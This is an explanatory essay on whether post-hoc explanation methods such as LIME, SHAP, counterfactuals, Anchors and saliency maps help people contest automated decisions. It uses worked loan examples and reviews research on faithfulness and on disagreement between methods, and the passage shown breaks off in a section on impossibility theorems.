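# Do after-the-fact explanations of AI decisions let people contest and correct them?

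## What must an explanation do before a decision can be contested and corrected?

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use machine-learning systems, software that learns its rules from past data, to make decisions about people or to advise the professionals who make them. Often nobody can follow how such a system reaches its answer. Over the past decade, computer scientists have therefore built software that generates reasons for a decision after the system has made it, hoping to help people understand decisions and catch the wrong ones. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions, and scholars have argued ever since over whether explanations help people do so.

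Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a woman called Aisha who applies for a mortgage. The bank's automated system rejects her application because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. But the bank has the ratio wrong, perhaps because a clerk mistyped a figure, the formula is faulty, or the records are out of date.

To get the refusal reversed, Aisha must first learn that it was based on the ratio and what the bank's cut-off is. She can then calculate her ratio and see that she was under the limit. Next, she needs somewhere to send her payslips, an employee who must read them, and a bank that will correct the record and run the application again. Software can help her learn about the ratio, but the later steps depend on how the bank handles complaints and on who can make it act.

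The applicant might not even learn about the ratio, because several explanations of the same refusal can be true at once and the bank might give her a different one, such as the size of her deposit. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could find input errors more easily by showing applicants their records and asking whether the records are correct. That would catch the typing mistake and the stale record, but it would miss the faulty formula unless the bank also showed her the ratio it had computed.

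### The basic terms

The model is the part of the system that turns items of information, called features, into an output, such as a score or a yes or no. Aisha's income and her debts are features. An interpretable model uses a calculation simple enough for a person to follow in full. The usual example is a short decision tree, which asks a few questions in a fixed order.

A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) attributes this to either complexity or secrecy. A deep neural network is complex because it may combine thousands of features through millions of numerical weights, and its own engineers may be unable to say which parts of the input mattered. Secrecy can make even a simple model a black box, as when a company sells a public agency a decision tree that anyone could follow on paper, then refuses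 to disclose it by claiming it is a trade secret.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces afterward, rather than one read directly from the model. Some methods produce a feature attribution, which assigns each feature a share of the credit or blame for the output. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In an often-repeated example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered them one at £45,000.

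Human decision-makers also give reasons after the fact, and those reasons are not always honest. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, observe that people who make high-stakes decisions must often write down their reasons while deciding, to guard against an inaccurate account later. A post-hoc explanation of a model lacks that safeguard. Busuioc notes that the explaining software may even use different variables from the model, so its explanation is an approximation.

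### Four aims that people run together

People who ask for an explanation of a decision can want different things. Aisha may only want to understand why the bank refused her. She may want recourse, which means accepting the refusal as valid and changing her own circumstances to get a better decision next time. She may want to contest the refusal, which means challenging it as wrong and demanding that the bank change it. Or she may doubt that the bank should use such a system on anyone, and want the bank to justify the system as a whole.

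Recourse and contesting are easy to confuse because both end with Aisha getting her mortgage. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish them by whether the bank was right about her. In recourse, the bank was right that she would not have repaid, and good advice helps her become able to repay and so get a different decision. When she contests, she claims that she would have repaid all along, so only the decision has to change.

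The two aims also call for different explanations. Huang and Grote's second invented character, Kenji, is turned down for a job. Suppose the model would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, and would also have accepted him if he were white and everything else were the same. The fact about experience is useful advice, while the fact about race is evidence of discrimination and gives him grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. Developers of explanation software for recourse try to leave out features that people cannot change, because telling someone to be younger or of another race doesn't help them. This also leaves out much of what someone like Kenji would need for a complaint.

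Justifying a system is also different from contesting a single decision, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time may be defensible as a policy and still be wrong about Aisha. The evidence for a system is its record over a whole population, and Huang and Grote place the burden of proof on the developers and the institutions that use the model. Someone contesting a decision has to find the error themselves.

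Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the first for a decision to count as contestable. That seems a sensible starting point, because an applicant outside the bank can rarely prove the whole case. But a review process that always upheld the original decision would meet their standard, and Aisha would still be refused.

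### Accountability needs someone who can answer back

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, whose conduct is in question, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify that conduct to the forum. The forum can then question the actor and reach a verdict, which can have consequences for the actor. This definition, which Busuioc later applied to AI, is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" is often a synonym for openness or good conduct.

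Under Bovens's definition, an official who can choose whether to give an account, and what to put in it, is not accountable. Nor is an official who only publishes information to the public, since no particular body has to examine it. Bovens therefore treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability. He also requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor has only engaged in a "non-committal provision of information". The consequences may be fines, a resignation or bad publicity. The forum may also be able to block or amend the actor's decision, which is the consequence that matters most to Aisha. The forum need not have that power itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but parliament can put pressure on the minister responsible.

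Suppose the bank sends Aisha a letter with an automatically generated reason for its refusal. The letter informs her, but she has no way to question it, nobody independent has judged the refusal, and the bank risks nothing if the reason turns out to be bad. The letter does not even complete the first stage of Bovens's process, which requires the actor to justify its conduct as well as explain it. "Your debt-to-income ratio was too high" does not explain why the bank treats the ratio as a good sign of default, or why it put the cut-off where it did. Only people at the bank can answer for those choices. Busuioc likewise argues that in public agencies, the people who build, buy and use the system must answer for it. When an official decides with a model's advice, those people must account for both the advice and what the official did with it.

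Holding the bank to account and correcting its decision can also happen separately. A regulator might fine the bank for its faulty formula while Aisha's refusal stands, or a sympathetic manager might approve her mortgage but leave the formula in place for the next applicant. Correction covers both reversing the wrong decision and fixing the data or the model that caused it.

### Who the explanation is for

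The affected person knows her own circumstances better than anyone, but she usually knows little about the model, the law or how other applicants fared. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a string of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency for equal employment. Vredenburgh asks what a Kyle Behm with a different father would have done with the same information; more often than not, he would have done nothing.

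The operator is the professional who sees the AI's output and makes or approves the decision, such as a loan officer, doctor or judge. An operator who spots a mistake can stop it before it does any harm, so no appeal is needed. But the operator may have no more insight into the model than the affected person. Busuioc thinks it unlikely that judges can assess the data and assumptions behind a risk score, and expects users who cannot do so to take the scores at face value.

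Outside overseers, such as courts, regulators, ombudsmen and auditors, can examine many cases together, and some can compel an answer. If the bank's formula is faulty, Aisha sees one odd refusal, but an auditor with a thousand files could see a pattern. The auditor needs different evidence than Aisha does. Wachter and colleagues, the leading advocates of counterfactual explanations, concede that these do not provide the statistical evidence needed to check a system for racial bias.

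### A four-part test

An explanation contributes to correcting a decision only if it passes on four counts:

1. Is it true to the model?
2. Can its audience use it?
3. Does it reveal errors?
4. Can someone then force a change?

The first property is faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. An unfaithful explanation is worse for Aisha than none, because she might spend weeks disputing a figure that played no part in the refusal. But a more faithful explanation can be less useful. Vredenburgh, who requires explanations to be both true and intelligible, admits that a simple one may leave out relevant factors, while people who cannot afford an expert may not understand a full one.

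An explanation can be accurate and clear without showing that anything went wrong. If the bank truthfully tells Aisha that a larger deposit would have secured the loan, she learns something about the model but nothing about the error in her file. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard methods can at best expose errors in cases similar to a person's own, which is not enough to overturn the decision that person received.

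The fourth question concerns institutions. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's output. They themselves think a person needs a way to submit a challenge and a process for reviewing it, as well as an explanation. They cite reports that some American states using algorithms failed to notify people of decisions or tell them how to appeal. They also describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against the removal of content or similar measures. Many of the 230 had trouble, commonly because the platform gave no instructions or never replied.

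### Do explanations empower people?

Wachter and colleagues argue that people can act on a counterfactual without understanding the model. European law lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but it does not require the holder to say which data influenced a decision, so a person might have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual that mentions income narrows the search to that one item. It is also easy to produce and reveals few trade secrets. This is a good argument for cases like Aisha's, provided that she receives the right counterfactual. They also acknowledge that if a human reviewer sets the algorithm's result aside and decides afresh, an explanation of the original decision will have no practical effect on the new one.

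Vredenburgh argues that people need informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to plan around their rules. Because people cannot avoid dealing with employers, lenders and welfare offices, she thinks these institutions owe them the means to advocate for themselves. She wants institutions to describe the rule plainly and give the reasons for applying it, rather than offer a counterfactual about one person, and she wants free experts to help people use that information. Her best evidence comes from Australia, where the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. That rule could be stated in a sentence,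 but for a complex model the institution would have to publish a simplified version, and Vredenburgh accepts that some of these will be somewhat inaccurate. Where the stakes are high and the decision can harm people, she would sometimes forbid the opaque system.

Sceptics doubt that explanations shift much power. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, feared that the search for a right to an explanation would encourage a "transparency fallacy", which their later article *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) describes as "an illusion of remedy rather than anything substantively helpful". Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral reason to want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*,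 argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that a correct and usable explanation can increase the decision-maker's power. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency that tells parents what they must change to keep their child: attend appointments, stop drinking, move house. The explanation gives the parents a way to keep their child, but it leaves them little choice except to obey and no way to question whether the changes have anything to do with the child's safety. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system publicly, against standards that citizens have set through politics. The objection applies most strongly to explanations for recourse. It applies less to someone like Aisha, who wants to prove the bank wrong and doesn't intend to rearrange her life.

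Nobody in this dispute thinks an explanation is enough by itself. Vredenburgh herself writes that a person cannot use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits without an appeals process, and that an appeals process is useless if people do not know whether to appeal. The two sides disagree about what happens when institutions with weak appeals processes give explanations. Supporters expect people to use the explanations as leverage, while sceptics expect the institution to hand them over and consider the matter closed. The institution also usually chooses which of several true explanations to give, so it can pick the one least likely to cause trouble.

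## How do the methods produce their reasons?

Explanation software changes parts of a case, works out how the model's output changes, and turns the differences into reasons. Somebody has to decide what to compare the case with, so a lender can choose among several true explanations of the same loan refusal. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations, Anchors and, for images, saliency maps.

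The original papers date from 2013 to 2018, but the methods are still standard. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, reviewed 30 recent surveys covering more than 100 explanation algorithms. LIME, SHAP, Anchors and a counterfactual tool called DiCE were among the roughly one in eleven algorithms that appeared in ten or more surveys. Surveys show what researchers discuss, which may not be what banks and hospitals use. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, also describe such methods as widely used, and Freiesleben and colleagues report that LIME is the most common tool in lending and hiring for showing which way a feature pushes a decision.

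### An invented loan

Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income and debt, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 55. Leo earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and scores 40, so the lender refuses him. It has approved Ruth, who earns £36,000, owes £8,000 and scores 60, and Omar, who earns £50,000, owes £14,000 and scores 70. To find out how much each feature mattered, software can run the model on mixed cases, such as someone with Leo's income and Ruth's debt. These are the scores the example needs:

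| | Leo's debt (£20,000) | Omar's debt (£14,000) | Ruth's debt (£8,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo's income (£30,000) | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Ruth's income (£36,000) | 50 | – | 60 |
| Omar's income (£50,000) | 60 | 70 | – |

Income and debt interact. Raising Leo's income to Ruth's level adds ten points if he keeps his own debt, but none if he has hers. So there is no single number of points he lost because of his income, and each method needs a rule for choosing one.

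### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME for models too complicated to describe as a whole. They reasoned that such a model may still behave simply around a single case, much as a curve looks straight from close up. LIME makes altered copies of the case by removing parts of it at random, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on each copy and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME finds

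$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here x is the case and f is the model. Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts of x the copy keeps. The formula g comes from a family G of simple formulas, and the squared term measures how far g's prediction is from the model's output. The weight π_x(z) equals exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The weight shrinks as D grows, and σ sets how fast. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues apply it as a cap on the number of features the explanation may mention.

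In Leo's case, removing a feature can mean substituting Ruth's figure for his. Suppose σ is so small that only three cases count: Leo himself (40), Leo with Ruth's income (50) and Leo with Ruth's debt (60). One linear formula fits all three exactly. It starts at 70 and subtracts 10 for Leo's income and 20 for his debt. But it gives Ruth a score of 70, while the model gives her 60. If σ is large enough for all four cases, including Ruth's, to count equally, the best fit subtracts 5 for income and 15 for debt. Debt is the main reason either way, but increasing σ raises its weight from twice that of income to three times.

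LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist with 94 per cent accuracy on new examples. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were atheist.

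The method can also miss a reason, because it can attribute a decision only to the parts it removes. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches one by one will not show that the picture's overall colour led to the label.

### SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of this rule to explain models and brought them together under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and the model's output is the winnings. The calculation starts from a reference case and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far each switch moves the score. It repeats this for every possible order of switching and averages the results:

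$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φ_i is the share of feature i, F is the full set of features, and S is any group of features that leaves out i. The score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values is v(S). The square bracket is the effect of switching feature i after the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, where |S| is the number of features in S and ! means factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1).

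Two features can be switched in only two orders, starting from Ruth's score of 60. Switching to Leo's income first leaves the score at 60, and switching to his debt then lowers it to 40, so income gets 0 and debt gets −20. In the opposite order, Leo's debt lowers the score to 50 and his income then lowers it to 40, so each gets −10. The averages are −5 for income and −15 for debt, which add up to −20, the whole gap between Leo's score and Ruth's.

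Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only Shapley's rule has all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference score. A missing feature gets no share. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's share cannot fall. They also found weights that make a LIME-style fit always return the Shapley shares.

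That weighted fit is useful in practice because the full calculation soon takes too long. The number of feature groups doubles with every added feature and passes a million at twenty features. Kernel SHAP therefore runs the fit on a sample of groups. TreeSHAP, a later version, quickly calculates exact shares for models made of decision trees.

### The choice of reference

Leo can also be compared with Omar, who scores 70. Replacing Omar's income with Leo's lowers the score to 50, and then replacing his debt lowers it to 40. In the other order, the debt change lowers the score to 60 and the income change lowers it to 40. In both orders, the income change lowers the score by 20 points and the debt change lowers it by 10, so the shares are −20 for income and −10 for debt.

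The main reason has switched from debt to income, although the model and Leo's details are the same. He owes far more than Ruth and earns far less than Omar. A lender that averaged over both comparisons would get −12.5 for each feature and have no main reason. The choice of comparison matters if Leo wants to contest the refusal, because one letter would lead him to check the lender's record of his debts and the other would lead him to check his income.

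None of these answers contains an arithmetical mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this "disagreement without error" and argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. SHAP software usually averages over a background dataset instead of using one person as the reference, but someone still has to choose the dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different background data can produce different explanations for the same person and model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that there is usually no neutral reference, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result. Zero debt, for example, is not a neutral reference because it is an unusually good record.

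Lenders face this choice when they explain a refusal. Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed comparing the refused applicant with a reference point that the model would accept. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how lenders turn the result into a letter. They group related features into factors, such as credit history, and report the factors with the largest shares. If a different factor has the largest share, the applicant gets a different reason.

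Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the leading reason for a refusal changes with the comparison group. They used simulated credit data, where they knew everyone's true risk of default, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared every refused applicant with 50 people drawn at random from those who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 narrow passers whom the model treated most like the applicant. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the comparison group fixed, changed it for only about 7 per cent. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason much more than the model's errors did.

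One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had a recent, seriously late payment and was using 53 per cent of their available credit. The gap in default risk between this applicant and the random group was 1.76 on the model's scale. Late payments contributed 1.87, which is more than the whole gap because other features counted in the applicant's favour. Credit use contributed −0.07. The gap with the similar group was 1.75, but everyone in that group also had late payments, and they used only 27 per cent of their credit on average. In this comparison, late payments contributed only 0.61 and credit use contributed 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the contributions changed so much, so it is not typical. They also note that the American rules on credit refusals, known as Regulation B, and their official interpretations describe comparisons both with applicants at or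 just above the passing score and with all applicants. Lenders therefore have some room to choose.

Versions of SHAP also differ in how they fill in the features that have not yet switched. The common version draws them from the background data without regard to the applicant's other features, which can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The alternative draws them only from people who resemble the applicant in the features already switched. Sarpong and Commey report that some researchers object that this alternative confuses association with cause, while others object that the common version tests the model on cases it will never be given.

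### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation skips the shares and reports a changed case that gets a different decision. Wachter and colleagues find one by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where x is the original case, x′ is the changed one and y′ is the output the person wanted, which for Leo is 55. The function d measures the distance between the two cases. The number λ sets how much it matters to hit the target, and the software raises it until the changed case comes close enough.

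Ruth's and Omar's figures supply candidates. If Leo had Ruth's debt and kept his own income, he would score 60 and get the loan; with her income and his own debt he would score 50 and be refused. With Omar it is the other way round, because Omar's income alone takes Leo to 60 and Omar's debt alone takes him only to 50. The lender could truthfully tell Leo that he would have got the loan with debts of £8,000, or that he would have got it with an income of £50,000. (A full search would also try the figures in between and find a smaller change.)

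Which of these two is nearer depends on how the lender measures distance. In plain pounds, cutting the debt by £12,000 is a smaller change than raising the income by £20,000. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much the feature usually varies:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here k runs over the features, and MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value and the middle value. If that gap is £10,000 for incomes and £4,000 for debts, the rise in income has a distance of 2 and the cut in debt a distance of 3, so the income change is now nearer.

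Their own experiment shows that a poor distance measure can give an impossible result. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they searched for the smallest change that would raise the prediction to average. With an unscaled distance, the search returned an exam score of 20.6 and a grade-point average of 8.4, which is impossible. With the scaled distance, it returned an exam score of 34.9 and no change in grades.

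Freiesleben and colleagues note that most current tools search by rules of thumb, so they return a close case but not necessarily the nearest one. DiCE is designed to return several different counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues had already recommended. It would give Leo both the debt answer and the income answer, if the lender passed both on.

### Anchors

A linear explanation does not tell the reader how far it applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a film review that contains the phrase "not bad". LIME correctly credits "not" with making the review positive, and a reader might then expect "not" to help in a review that says "not good". Their alternative, an anchor, is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. A rule A that fits the case x is an anchor if

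$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\Pr\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }A\bigr]\ge\tau$$

Here f gives the decision, and z is a case drawn at random from those that meet the conditions. The precision, prec(A), is the probability that such a case gets the same decision as x. The minimum precision required is τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The software starts with an empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, and tests the candidates on sampled cases. It keeps the most precise one and repeats until the rule's precision reaches τ. If several rules pass, it picks the one with the widest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most cases.

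Suppose the three incomes and three debts in the table are all equally likely. People with Leo's debt would score 40, 50 or 60 depending on their income, so the condition "debt of £20,000" predicts a refusal only two times in three. "Income of £30,000" is no more reliable. The rule passes only if it includes both conditions, and then Leo is the only person in the table it describes.

Anchors are more informative for people further from the borderline. In a model of loans from the website Lending Club, a credit score of 649 or below was enough alone for a prediction of "bad loan". For scores between 649 and 699, the anchor for "good loan" also required a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000.

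### Saliency maps

An image has a feature for every pixel, far too many to list. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman described saliency maps for image classifiers in 2013, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. For each pixel, the software calculates how fast the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly:

$$S_i=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here x_i is the brightness of pixel i, f(x) is the model's score for a label such as "tumour", and the fraction is the rate of change of the score with respect to that pixel. The software displays the values of S_i as a heat map over the picture. LIME, SHAP and Anchors can work with just the model's inputs and outputs, but this calculation has to work backwards through the network.

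The rate of change can be near zero in a region that decided the outcome. If the model's score has levelled off, a slight change to any one pixel barely moves it. Later methods try to repair this and the speckled look of the maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. Grad-CAM works from a late layer of the network and highlights broad regions instead of single pixels. Integrated Gradients adds up the rates of change along a gradual path from a reference image x′ to the real one:

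$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number α runs from 0, the reference image, to 1, the real one, so the result again depends on the choice of reference. Many programs use an all-black image, which makes the first bracket zero for every black pixel. A black pixel then gets no credit even if its darkness raised the score, which is a serious flaw for any scan on which a dark patch is the sign of disease. Sarpong and Commey list a blurred copy of the picture and the average image among the alternatives, each of which divides the credit differently.

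### What the calculations leave out

All these formulas use the model, the recorded case and some altered or reference cases. None of them uses Leo's true income, so the calculations above would be the same even if the lender had recorded it wrongly.

They also contain nothing about whether he would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions: the one a lender actually makes from an estimated risk and the recorded features, the one that the person's true features and true risk would justify, and the one that would match what the person goes on to do. The methods describe only the first. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about counterfactuals, which describe what a decision depended on and "need not reflect reality". Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. A counterfactual would correctly show that the trust depended on the star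 sign, even though that is a silly reason to trust someone.

The methods also do not assess fairness, although their explanations can supply evidence about it. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied Anchors to a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, one rule for "re-arrested" included being male, black and unmarried. They had to judge for themselves that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail, because Anchors reports a rule in the same way whatever features it contains. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that does not change someone's race is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

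## Do the explanations report what the model did?

Leo's lender can compute his SHAP shares correctly and still leave him with a wrong idea of how its model treats people like him. Researchers have to detect this with indirect tests, because nobody has a list of a complicated model's true reasons to compare the explanation with. The results suggest that an applicant who knows nothing else about the model should not rely on a feature attribution to predict what it would do in a slightly different case. A counterfactual is easier to check, because anyone who can run the model can try the changed case.

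### Tests that contradict each other

The most common tests delete features and measure how much the model's score changes. Comprehensiveness is the change when the tester deletes the features marked as important in the explanation, so a large change is good. Sufficiency is the change when the tester keeps only those features, so a small change is good.

Suppose a model starts everyone at 100 points. It subtracts 20 for a past bankruptcy, a missed mortgage payment, or both, and 5 for a low income. An applicant with all three scores 75. One explanation gives the bankruptcy as the main reason, and another gives the low income.

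Deleting the bankruptcy leaves the score at 75, because the missed payment still lowers it by 20 points. Deleting the low income raises the score to 80, so income is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. But bankruptcy is better by sufficiency, because the applicant scores 80 with only the bankruptcy left and 95 with only the low income left, and 80 is closer to the real score of 75.

Both tests are reasonable, but they rank the two explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes such reversals among accepted tests as a practical problem for developers and auditors. A dishonest developer could report whichever test the explanation passes. Another test checks whether the shares add up to the gap between the score and the reference score, but Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to make the shares add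 up pass it automatically. SHAP is one of these methods.

Researchers rely heavily on computed tests like these, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that the link between a good result and a person's understanding of the model is largely untested.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a cruder test that can be run without knowing the right answer. They replaced a neural network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and drew a new saliency map after each step. If the map describes the model, it should change as the model loses what it learned.

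Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while working back through the network, stayed almost the same even when randomisation had erased everything the network had learned. So did maps that combined it with Grad-CAM. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative pixels disappeared.

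In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that the network could only memorise wrong answers. If a saliency map stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A map can evidently look convincing because it traces the object in the photograph.

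The 2018 list of passes and failures has not held up well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The minimum requirement still holds, because a map that stays the same whatever the model has learned cannot explain the model. Passing proves much less than failing does, since a map can change with the model and still be wrong every time.

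### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation software at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy as a factor for refusing the loan and another showed it as a factor against refusing.

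Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. For images, the rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, but those from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

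The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Nearly all the interviewees said that the raw numbers from LIME and SHAP are not comparable, because LIME gives the slope of a fitted line and SHAP gives a share of the output. As Leo's case showed, two correct calculations can also disagree because they use different reference cases. But an applicant who receives only one explanation cannot know that another method would have produced a different reason.

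*XALIGN* (2026), which compared LIME and two versions of SHAP on credit and weather data, treats agreement between explanation methods as evidence that a result is not a quirk of one method, and conflict as a sign that an analyst should look more closely. That seems right as long as nobody has engineered the agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) showed that developers can train a model so that the explanation methods agree about it. A lender who did this would have consistent explanations whether or not they were good.

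### Recent evaluations

Evaluations from 2026 find some of the same weaknesses and a new one. LIME explains a case using randomly altered copies of it, so two runs can give different explanations for the same person. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's explanations varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking of the features more than grouping people's ages into bands did.

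SHAP is more consistent, but it can still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features directly. The correlation between attributions and real effects was about 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction, the latter indistinguishable from zero. An attribution can therefore be a weak guide to how much a feature matters and fail to show the direction of its effect. These internal features are very different from income or debt, so the figures may not carry over to a lender's model.

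The new weakness is that retraining a model can change the ranking of the features that matter most to it overall. Training involves some randomness, so if two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio, chance can decide which one the model uses more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found that 68 per cent had rankings that were unstable in this way.

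They also proved that no method can avoid the problem, and checked the proof by computer. If two equally good models rank income and the ratio in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change when the developer retrains, and a ranking that never changes must be wrong about one of them. The only alternative is to call the two factors tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP results of at least 25 models, which reduces the reversals to below 1 per cent. The average is useful for learning about the data but less useful to an applicant, because only one of those models refused the loan.

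*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that an explanation's stability depends on both the model and the method, so finding a method stable on one hospital's model would not show that it is stable on another's.

### What a share cannot tell an applicant

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that someone who reads that income counted against them can be wrong to draw the natural conclusion that more income would help. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the model, this conclusion may be no better than a guess.

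Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the gap between the person's score and the average reference score. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's effect.

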